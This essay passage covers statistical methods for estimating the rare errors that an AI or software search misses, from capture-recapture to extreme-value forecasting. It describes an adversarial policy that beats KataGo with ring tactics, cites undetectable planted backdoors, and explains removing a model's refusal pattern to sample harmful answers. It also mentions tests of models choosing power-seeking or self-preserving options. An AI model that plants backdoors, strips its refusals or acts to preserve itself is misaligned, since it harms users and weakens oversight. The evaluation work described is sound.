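The error can also be expressed as an odds ratio, ψ, which measures how strongly the two searchers' finds go together and equals 1 if they are independent:

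kinds both missed = ψ × (kinds only the first found) × (kinds only the second found) / (kinds both found).

Lincoln–Petersen assumes ψ is 1, which gives 14 × 10/12, or about 12 undiscovered kinds. If ψ were 2, there would be about 23, and if it were 5, about 58. In the example with 240 kinds, ψ is about 17.5. The physicians can't calculate ψ from their lists, because they would need to know how many kinds they both missed.

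### Shared difficulty without communication

The same problem affects the majority-vote systems described earlier, in which several teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such programs would fail independently. They let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

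average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term. So programs that people write independently will fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

Highly reliable programs can still be far from independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, 99% of inputs cause no failures at all, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, but two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Getting a majority vote's failure probability below 1 in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

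The same algebra applies to searchers, with θ as the chance that a randomly chosen physician misses a given kind. Since the variance of θ can't be negative, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from two physicians from the same pool will tend to be too low unless all kinds are equally easy to find.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

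The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. A Virginia program that failed 2,297 times and a California program that failed 936 times failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance. The odds ratio for that pair is roughly 270, so the odds ratio of 17.5 in the triage example is not implausibly high.

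The students had made some of the same mistakes in reasoning. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, considered only one of the two angles at which this happens. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small application and may not extend to others. Still, it shows that people who work independently can share many blind spots, and physicians who trained on the same textbooks could easily do so too.

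### Divided territory and false reports

The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose the classifier has 60 kinds of error, 30 that affect children and 30 that affect adults. A paediatrician finds 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, and a physician who treats adults does the reverse. Each finds 27 kinds, but only about five are the same, so together they find 49 of the 60. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 27 × 27/5, or about 146. The hospital would think 97 kinds were still undiscovered, when the real number is 11.

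Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a case of this from their earlier work on mathematics textbooks. They extracted cross-references by label and by name. An author citing a result needs only one of these, so the search by name found only 21.4% of the references that the search by label found. They treat the resulting estimate of what both searches missed as only a rough guide.

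False reports have a similar effect, because a kind of error that doesn't exist lengthens one list but rarely appears on both. If five of the first physician's 26 kinds and four of the second's 22 were false alarms, the estimate based on real kinds would be 21 × 18/12, or about 32, instead of 48. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a large computer-written proof, where they could count every use of one part of the proof by another. About 82% of the uses that a simple text search reported were real, and the estimate came out at 1.22 times the true number. They point out that this had to happen because their other list was complete, which makes the estimate equal to the true number divided by 0.82.

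The physicians also have to decide which entries on their lists describe the same kind of error. If they miss four of the 12 matches because they described those kinds differently, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 72. Missed matches push the estimate up, while differences in how easy the kinds are to find push it down, so the estimate can be about right by accident.

### Three or more searchers

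With a third searcher, the hospital can relax the assumption that pairs of searchers are independent. Each kind of error falls into one of eight groups, according to which of the three found it. The hospital can count the kinds in seven of these groups, but not in the eighth, which contains the kinds that all three missed.

A *log-linear model* describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is a baseline, a term for each searcher, and an *interaction* term for each pair, which lets the two find the same kinds more or less often than chance would give. That makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 terms, which seven counts are just enough to determine. If n110 is the number of kinds that the first and second searchers found and the third missed, and so on for the other groups, the estimated number that everyone missed is

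n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011).

But the full description needs an eighth term, the interaction among all three searchers, and there is no eighth count to estimate it from, so the model has to set this term to zero. That amounts to assuming that the odds ratio between the first two searchers, measured among the kinds that the third found, also applies to the kinds that the third missed.

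In the example with 240 kinds, this assumption fails badly. Suppose a third physician also has a 50% chance of finding each easy kind and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. The odds ratio between the other two physicians is about 1.5 among the kinds the third finds, nearly all of which are easy, and about 25 among the kinds the third misses. Together the three find 42 kinds on average, and the formula estimates that 12 remain undiscovered, for a total of 54, when the true number undiscovered is 198.

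Adding more searchers doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Four searchers divide the kinds into 16 groups according to who found them, and the hospital can count all but the group that nobody found. It therefore can't estimate the interaction among all four searchers and has to assume a value for it. More searchers do have more chances to find hard kinds, but if each searcher has a 1% chance of finding any given hard kind, it would take about 69 searchers to find half of them.

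### Tests on software documents

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people independently inspect a document. Eick and colleagues, who introduced the method to inspections, applied it to 13 review sessions but had no true totals to compare with the estimates. They instead asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the answers were consistent with the estimates, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). This is weak support, because the inspectors' intuition comes from the defects they noticed.

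Briand and colleagues did know the total number of defects. Software professionals at NASA inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, and the researchers compared several methods of estimating that total, using every possible team of a given size. The median estimates were consistently too low. With three inspectors, the best method was more than 27% too low. With four or more, methods that let some defects be easier to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Some of the other methods occasionally gave estimates that were far too high.

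Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute low estimates to the method's unmet assumptions. They propose grouping defects that are more similar in how easy they are to find, then estimating each group separately. This can help when the searchers' finds overlap in every group. But in the 240-kind example, each physician finds two hard kinds, and the physicians usually have none of these in common. Even if someone could label the hard group correctly, Chapman's formula would give 3 × 3/1 − 1 = 8 hard kinds instead of 200.

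*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed evaluations of the method. Most of them recommended an estimator called the jackknife, which Briand and colleagues had also preferred for teams of four. With k searchers, its simplest form takes the total number of kinds found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one searcher found. If a fourth physician with the same chances as the third joins the search for the 240 kinds, the jackknife gives a total of just under 60. The review also found plenty of evaluations but a lack of experience of using the method in practice.

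The NASA result is encouraging for documents in which a typical inspector has a fair chance of noticing most defects, but less so for rare errors in a classifier. The known totals included only defects that somebody had found, so a defect that nobody ever found would not have counted against the estimates.

### Counting actions missing from an agent's logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, November 2026) applied capture–recapture to the actions of AI agents. The study replayed recorded sessions in which agents worked through queues of tickets. One kind of log recorded actions as they were sent, and another recorded them as they were received. A third record was the final state of the environment, which shows what the agent changed unless a later action overwrote or undid it. A separate ledger held the exact number of actions, which the estimator did not use.

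In the main test, Theodoro shut down the components that deliver the two logs for 15 to 45 seconds in each run, so both logs lost actions at the same time. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in neither log nor in the final state. The estimator treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other. It then applied Lincoln–Petersen, with an interval wide enough to allow for losses that come in blocks.

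The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly when the laptop running the tests had been asleep or on battery power. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. But 20 of the excluded runs left complete records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those, so the exclusions probably didn't hide many failures.

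Adding the final state improved the estimates. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. The outage affected both logs, so their overlap gave little information about what both had missed. The final state also missed actions, but this was because of overwriting, which was unrelated to the outage. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest, so the odds ratio between the two lists was close to 1, with a median of 1.04.

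In four other studies, Theodoro took complete records of agents' actions and deleted entries in different ways. Under favourable conditions, about 95% of the intervals contained the true count. The table shows the results when one of these conditions failed.

| What went wrong | Intervals that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
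| The agent ran many actions through a tool whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| A log lost all the records of a script together | 47% |
| The logs lost records in blocks of 12 actions | 56% |
| The logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state doesn't show | 19% |

The output showed no sign of these failures. In the last case, the intervals were barely wider than usual, and a rerun with different random losses gave 25%. Theodoro concludes that someone has to check the conditions by examining how the system records its actions, because the estimate can't show whether they hold.

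The successful test involved one set-up and one type of loss, and its runs reused the same recorded sessions. Its two logs were also designed to record every action and lost some by accident, so no large group of actions was almost certain to be missing from both. The hospital can't rule out a kind of error that every search would almost certainly miss. It can still choose a second source whose gaps have a different cause, such as records of what later happened to the patients.

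### Do AI searchers count as independent?

Theodoro also mentions two projects that apply capture–recapture to the output of language models. Hirashima's VSAT estimates how complete a web application's security audit is when language models carry it out from several angles, or "lenses", treating each lens as a separate searcher. Kansal used several language models as judges to count wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

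Searching from several angles may well find more flaws than searching from one. But if one model supplies all the angles, a flaw it doesn't recognise could be missing from every list. The lists would then overlap heavily on the flaws it does recognise, making the audit look nearly complete.

The obvious alternative is to use different models, which are now cheap enough to run in large numbers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many versions of the same program, which used to be too expensive for most purposes. This again raises Knight and Leveson's question of whether the versions fail independently.

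The available measurements suggest they will not. Kim and colleagues, who compared the 71 models discussed earlier, also examined 349 models on a second set of exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Choosing models from different companies reduced this agreement by only about seven percentage points on these questions and two on the earlier set. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

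Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. They therefore used

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The result is 0 for independent models and higher if they make similar mistakes. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This would make overlap between AI searchers a worse guide to completeness just as the searchers improve.

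They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Searchers that resemble the model they are checking would therefore tend to miss the same errors.

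Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and neither compared the kinds of errors that models find when they search for them. Rao and Callison-Burch found more recently that language models repeated nearly all of a grading model's most confident errors. That result suggests the same conclusion, but it concerns single verdicts rather than whole searches.

A hospital could measure the dependence between its own AI searchers by planting faults. Suppose it plants 100, and one searcher misses 30 and the other 40. If the searchers were independent, they would miss about 12 of the same faults. If they miss 25 of the same faults instead, the odds ratio is about 18. Using that value for ψ with the original lists of 26 and 22 kinds would raise the estimate of undiscovered kinds from 12 to about 210. The test can show that two searchers are dependent, but planted faults may be easier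 to find than natural ones, so finding no dependence on planted faults doesn't establish that the searchers are independent on natural ones.

### Drawing the second list at random

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate works even when one searcher finds some items far more easily than others, as long as the other searcher is equally likely to find each item. No physician or language model searches that way, but a random sample gives every error the same chance of being found, if the hospital counts individual errors instead of kinds of error.

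Suppose the hospital finalizes its list of 36 known kinds of error and then makes 3,000 random checks, which find 40 confident errors. If 31 of these are of kinds on the list, the list covers about 78% of the classifier's confident errors. As in the split-sample method, the other nine give a 95% upper bound of 0.52%, or about 3,100 a year, on the rate of errors that the list doesn't cover. This bound doesn't depend on how the physicians compiled the list, how similar their training was or whether they talked to each other.

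## Why can rare, structured errors escape any affordable search?

Suppose the triage classifier misjudges every patient who meets one particular condition and is right about everyone else. One prediction in a million involves such a patient. The physicians' 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including one, and they would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance.

A model processes far more inputs in real use than in any test. A hospital that makes 600,000 confident predictions a year has a 45% chance of meeting the fault in that time. About 1,700 such hospitals would together make a billion predictions a year, and about 1,000 of those would be failures. A flight-control computer that processes ten independent inputs a second would meet a fault of this size about every 28 hours.

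The upper bound from a clean search still holds here, because it limits the error rate to 0.1% and this fault's rate is a thousand times lower.

### A limit on every search

A search can do much better than random checks only if something indicates where the failing inputs are. Suppose nothing does, so that before the search begins, every input has the same probability p of failing, where p is the share of all inputs that fail. The searcher makes n checks and may choose each one based on the earlier results.

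Imagine first running this search on a twin of the model that lacks the fault, and writing down the n inputs it checks. (If the method uses random numbers, draw them beforehand, so that the list is fixed.) Now run the same search on the real model. The two models behave identically except on the failing inputs, so the search follows the same list until it reaches a failing input. It finds the fault only if at least one input on the list fails. Each input does so with probability p, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

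chance of finding the fault ≤ n × p.

Adapting to earlier results doesn't help, because until the first error turns up, the searcher has learned nothing about where the fault is. If a fault affects one input in a million, no method has more than a 0.3% chance of finding it with 3,000 checks.

A 95% chance of finding a failure takes at least 950,000 checks, compared with 3 million if the checks are random. A searcher can achieve the lower figure by never repeating an input, if there are exactly a million possible inputs and one of them fails. A better search order can therefore save at most about two-thirds of the work.

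The limit is an average over all the places where the fault could be, so every search method has at least one place where it does no better than that average. A developer can't rule out a fault there just by describing the search procedure, however impressive it is.

This also partly answers Kaur's open question of whether an adaptive search could find rare harms with far fewer than 1/p trials. It can't unless something indicates where the harms are.

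### Three kinds of clue

One possible clue is smoothness. If similar inputs get similar results, one test covers many cases. Suppose the physicians knew that any fault in the classifier must affect a range of body temperatures at least 0.1 degrees wide. They could make up 70 test patients, with temperatures spaced evenly between 35 and 42 degrees, and be sure of hitting the fault, however rare patients with those temperatures are in practice. The np limit still applies, but p is now the fault's share of the made-up patients, which is at least 1 in 70.

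The method needs many more test patients when a fault depends on several measurements at once. With four measurements, each divided into 70 steps, the physicians would need about 24 million.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that software can't be assumed to behave smoothly, because programs fail from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from some identifiable stress getting too high. Neural networks are a less extreme case, since their outputs usually change continuously with their inputs, but that change can be very steep. The right answer can also change when the output hardly does. For example, the classifier that has learned colour gives nearly the same output for a white dog as for a white cat.

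Access to the model's internals can also guide the search. A conventional program might contain a line that handles patients over 110 differently, and a programmer who reads that line can test it immediately. A neural network has no such line, but someone who can calculate how each input affects the output can move step by step towards an error instead of relying on chance. Without access to the internals, some deliberate faults may be impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant faults that no feasible number of queries would detect.

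A good guess about the cause is probably the hospital's most useful clue. If a physician suspects the right condition, one made-up patient is enough to reveal a fault that always occurs under it. A rougher guess can also help. Suppose the physicians know only that the fault is within a particular thousandth of the inputs. It affects 1 in 1,000 inputs in that group, so 3,000 random checks there have a 95% chance of finding it. The physicians would have to make up most of these patients, because the year's records contain only about 600 from the group. If the guess is wrong, finding no errors in the group doesn't limit how common the fault could be elsewhere.

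### How much faults differ in size

Experiments show that ordinary software can contain faults that affect only about one input in a million, often in the same program as very common faults.

Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, ran programs on random inputs and compared the results with those of older programs already in use. They corrected each fault as it appeared. After each run, they restored the original program and started again with new random inputs, 50 times in all. This let them estimate how often each fault would cause a failure. The table shows the faults in one program, a missile-tracking simulation.

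| Fault | Runs in which it appeared, out of 50 | Share of inputs affected | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong method for a triangle's angles | 50 | 46% | 5 |
| Wrong equation for a triangle's area | 50 | 44% | 6 |
| Another wrong equation for the area | 50 | 6.4% | 46 |
| Wrong subscripts | 50 | 3.3% | 90 |
| Arccosine of a number outside −1 to 1 | 50 | 0.050% | 5,900 |
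| Division by zero | 49 | 0.035% | 8,500 |
| A seventh fault | 1 | 0.0006% | 516,000 |

The most common fault affected about 79,000 times as many inputs as the rarest. A search with 3,000 random checks would almost certainly find the first four faults and probably the next two, but would have less than a 2% chance of finding the seventh.

The rate for the seventh fault is very uncertain because it appeared only once in about 170,000 inputs. The table probably also understates how much fault rates vary, because any rarer faults would usually not have appeared.

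Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, had found widely varying rates in an earlier experiment, and this variation invalidated many of the reliability models then in use. *Software Reliability* later recalculated the results for one of those programs, which failed on 98% of inputs at first, 10.7% after one correction and 0.27% after two. The next three corrections reduced the rate only to 0.20%, 0.10% and 0.06%. *An experiment in software reliability*, which tested radar-tracking programs for NASA, also found large differences between faults.

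Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that affect many inputs tend to appear first. Each correction therefore removes a smaller fault than the last, and the next fault takes longer to find. In a command and control system they studied, the estimated average time to the next failure was 3.7 times as long after the 130th failure as after the 40th, but reaching the 130th had taken nearly 12 times as much total testing as reaching the 40th.

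They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A tester with one computer would almost certainly never see such a fault. But if 10,000 computers ran the software continuously, each of these faults would cause about two failures a year, and a system may have many of them.

### When the mix of inputs changes

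A fault's size depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur, so it isn't a fixed property of the program. Nagel and colleagues tested this by running the same satellite calculation program in two studies. They spread the locations evenly over the Earth in the first study and used more locations near the equator in the second.

One fault affected about 1 input in 97 in the first study but none of the 6,425 inputs in the second. Someone who had seen only the second study could have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the fault affected fewer than 1 input in 2,000. That limit would have been correct for a mix of locations that favours the equator, but too low by a factor of more than 20 for the original mix. Another fault became over five times as common. The program's overall failure rate before any corrections hardly changed, from 25% to 27%, so someone who looked only at that rate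 would have missed how much the individual faults had changed.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. If an outbreak raised the share of patients with the dangerous condition from one in a million to one in 100, the classifier's errors would rise from 0.6 to 6,000 a year, even though the classifier hadn't changed and the 3,000 clean checks had been done correctly.

To apply the bound to a new mix of patients, the hospital has to assume a limit on how much the mix has changed. If no type of patient has become more than k times as common, the new error rate is at most k times the old one. With k = 2, the bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%. In the outbreak, k is 10,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The hospital can check k for characteristics it records, such as age, but not for a condition nobody has thought to record.

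Kaur gives a general argument about language models. Suppose all the prompts that cause harmful answers belong to a group that is extremely rare in a test but makes up nearly all real use. The model could pass the test and still give harmful answers to almost everyone. A clean test therefore gives no upper bound on the harm rate in use unless someone can justify an assumption that links the test prompts to real use.

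AdvBench and HarmBench show how weak that link can be. Their prompts are over three times as similar to one another as to real users' queries. Kaur also measured the distances between whole sets of prompts and found the two suites about as far from each other as from the users' queries.

These measurements compare texts, not the model's answers to them. How similar two prompts are might not show whether they are equally safe, so we can't use the gap to set k.

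### Subgroups without a label

A test can hide a model's failure even when it includes many of the patients the model fails on. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, a model for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition and is visible in the image.

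The model's overall AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without, was 0.87. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. So the model was worse at recognising a collapsed lung in untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

This subgroup was common enough that a few hundred random checks would have included many of its members. It escaped notice because the dataset's labels didn't distinguish patients with drains from those without. Once a radiologist had labeled which patients had drains, the difference was easy to measure.

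Researchers have since built tools that look for such subgroups automatically, usually by grouping similar inputs on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested several in *Domino* (2022), on 1,235 cases where they knew which subgroup the model got wrong. Their own method did best, but it correctly identified only 36% of the subgroups. These tools also need enough errors to form a group, so they can't find a subgroup that appears in the sample once or not at all.

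Random checks give a much weaker bound on the error rate in a rare subgroup. After 3,000 clean checks, the classifier could still make 600 errors a year. If they all fell in a subgroup of 6,000 patients, that subgroup's error rate would be 10%, and if they fell in a subgroup of 600, every prediction in it could be wrong. Bounding the error rate at 10% in a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of predictions takes about 30,000 random checks, because only about 30 of them will involve its members. If the records identify those patients, the physicians can check 30 of them directly and get the same bound.

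### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

An adversary can trigger a rare error as often as they like. If they discover which details in a patient's record cause the classifier to fail, they can include those details in every record they submit. The classifier's error rate on those records is then 100%, whatever its rate on everyone else's.

The best-studied example comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is much better than any human at ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo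 that examined about 4,000 positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to use the same strategy without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

In ordinary games between strong players, such rings seldom decide the result, so testing KataGo on more ordinary games would have been a very slow way to find the weakness. The attackers instead trained their opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could see how its network would respond to any position. They began with versions that looked ahead very little and were easier to beat, then moved to harder ones. This gave the opponent partial successes to learn from, whereas the np limit assumes a searcher has none.

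KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The new versions defended well against the original attack. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents that beat these versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, alternating over nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attack and training an opponent to find another.

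| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | A variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | A ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | A long ring, by a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

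The last two attackers used 26% and less than 5% of the computing power it took to train the version each attacked. The defences helped somewhat, since these attackers won less often than the original one had, especially when KataGo examined many positions. But the version trained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, so anyone who tested it only on those would have thought the problem nearly solved. To a human player, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning a general defence.

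*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists five programs besides KataGo that lose to the ring attack, including Leela Zero and FineArt. All of them used the same general type of neural network, so the researchers trained a program with a different type, a vision transformer, and it lost to the attack too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

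Recent games show that ordinary play reveals little about this weakness. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In its account, Shin won the second game conventionally, using a long opening sequence to leave KataGo less room to catch up and then protecting his lead. The world's best player thus needed a substantial handicap to win by normal means, whereas an expert who knows the ring attack has beaten programs of this kind without one.

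It is less clear how well the attack works on the latest programs. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently senseless moves. His claim fits the published attacks, but the article is a user's post and gives no game records or program versions. The measurements by Tseng and colleagues are much stronger evidence, but the newest version of KataGo they tested is from May 2024, and its developer has had more than two years since to improve it.

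## Can errors too rare to sample be estimated in other ways?

Engineers who design a flood wall may need to know the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood when they have only 50 years of records. If the records showed only whether the river had topped a 10-metre mark each year, 50 years without a flood would put an upper bound of about 6% on the yearly risk. But if the records give the river's highest level in every year, the engineers can see how quickly floods become rarer as their height increases, and extrapolate to levels higher than any on record.

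Researchers have tried the same idea on language models. They replace the yes-or-no result of a check with a quantity that varies by degree, measure it where bad outputs are common enough to see, and extrapolate to where they are rare. Most of this work concerns harmful outputs rather than confident errors, but the statistics are similar.

A language model provides a graded quantity because it normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates. Suppose the hospital replaces its classifier with a language model that writes triage advice, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving dangerous advice for a particular patient record. A single check of that record would almost certainly find nothing wrong, but someone could still try to estimate the chance of dangerous advice.

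Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple case. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token, on inputs from a distribution they had specified exactly. The model gives that token a score on every input, even when another token scores higher. The best method they tried was importance sampling, which uses the importance weights described earlier. Harmful answers are harder to study because they can be hundreds of tokens long and take many different forms, and nobody can specify exactly what users will ask.

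### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how bad the worst of 100,000 queries would be if a developer had tested only 1,000. Their method has four steps:

1. For each tested query, estimate its *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one output shows the bad behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
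3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score that about one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the flood estimates. In large samples from many distributions, the highest value follows one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a nearly straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues offer a loose argument for expecting this shape, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

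Suppose one tested query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If the straight line holds, it halves again each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
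| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

Sampling one output from each of the 1,000 tested queries would almost certainly reveal no bad outputs. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a bad output nearly a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence that gives the information, which the model can calculate without writing any answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a method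 that fits a bell curve to all the scores were wrong by a factor of about 250 and were too low 72% of the time. With 1,000 tested queries, the first method's average error fell to a factor of about 22.

These factors matter less than their size suggests, because the probability of an exact sentence can be so small that it hardly matters whether it is one in a trillion or one in 50 trillion. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the settings, the figure was 72%.

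The longest forecasts estimated the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries, with one output each, would produce the sentence. Those made from 1,000 tested queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

A smaller test was closer to real use. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and p was the share of answers that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest p from up to 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the highest value already seen would remain the highest. But this approach needs far more answers per query. Getting 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 answers, enough to run all 10,000 queries ten times.

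Jones and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions that offer the model a power-seeking or self-preserving option. They forecast the probability that the model would choose that option under the worst of many system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Anthropic reports that these forecasts were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. The advantage was much smaller when no tested prompt had yet made the model favour the bad option, which is when developers most need a forecast. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for simpler methods.

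The method assumes that the tested queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and it depends on only ten values, which vary by chance from one test to another. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they also acknowledge that even their largest deployments were small enough to test directly. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as any forecast they tested.

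### Rare outputs from known inputs

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the step that takes the most compute, sampling many answers to each query. The paper first shows why single answers can mislead. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with its usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

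Some of that rise may come from mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. A judge that flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but their accuracy tests can't detect this problem because the same judge graded both sets of answers they compared.

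Their method applies importance weighting to a deliberately unsafe version of the model:

1. Compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove that pattern, so that the model refuses less often.
3. Sample answers from this unsafe version and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
4. Give each harmful answer its importance weight, which is the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's.

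Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in five. Five hundred answers from the original would have a 95% chance of including nothing harmful. Five hundred from the unsafe version would include about 100 harmful ones, with an average weight of 1/2,000, which gives

100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

The weights can be calculated directly, because each model's probability for any answer can be computed. To keep the weights from varying too much, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' token probabilities or have the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose these settings.

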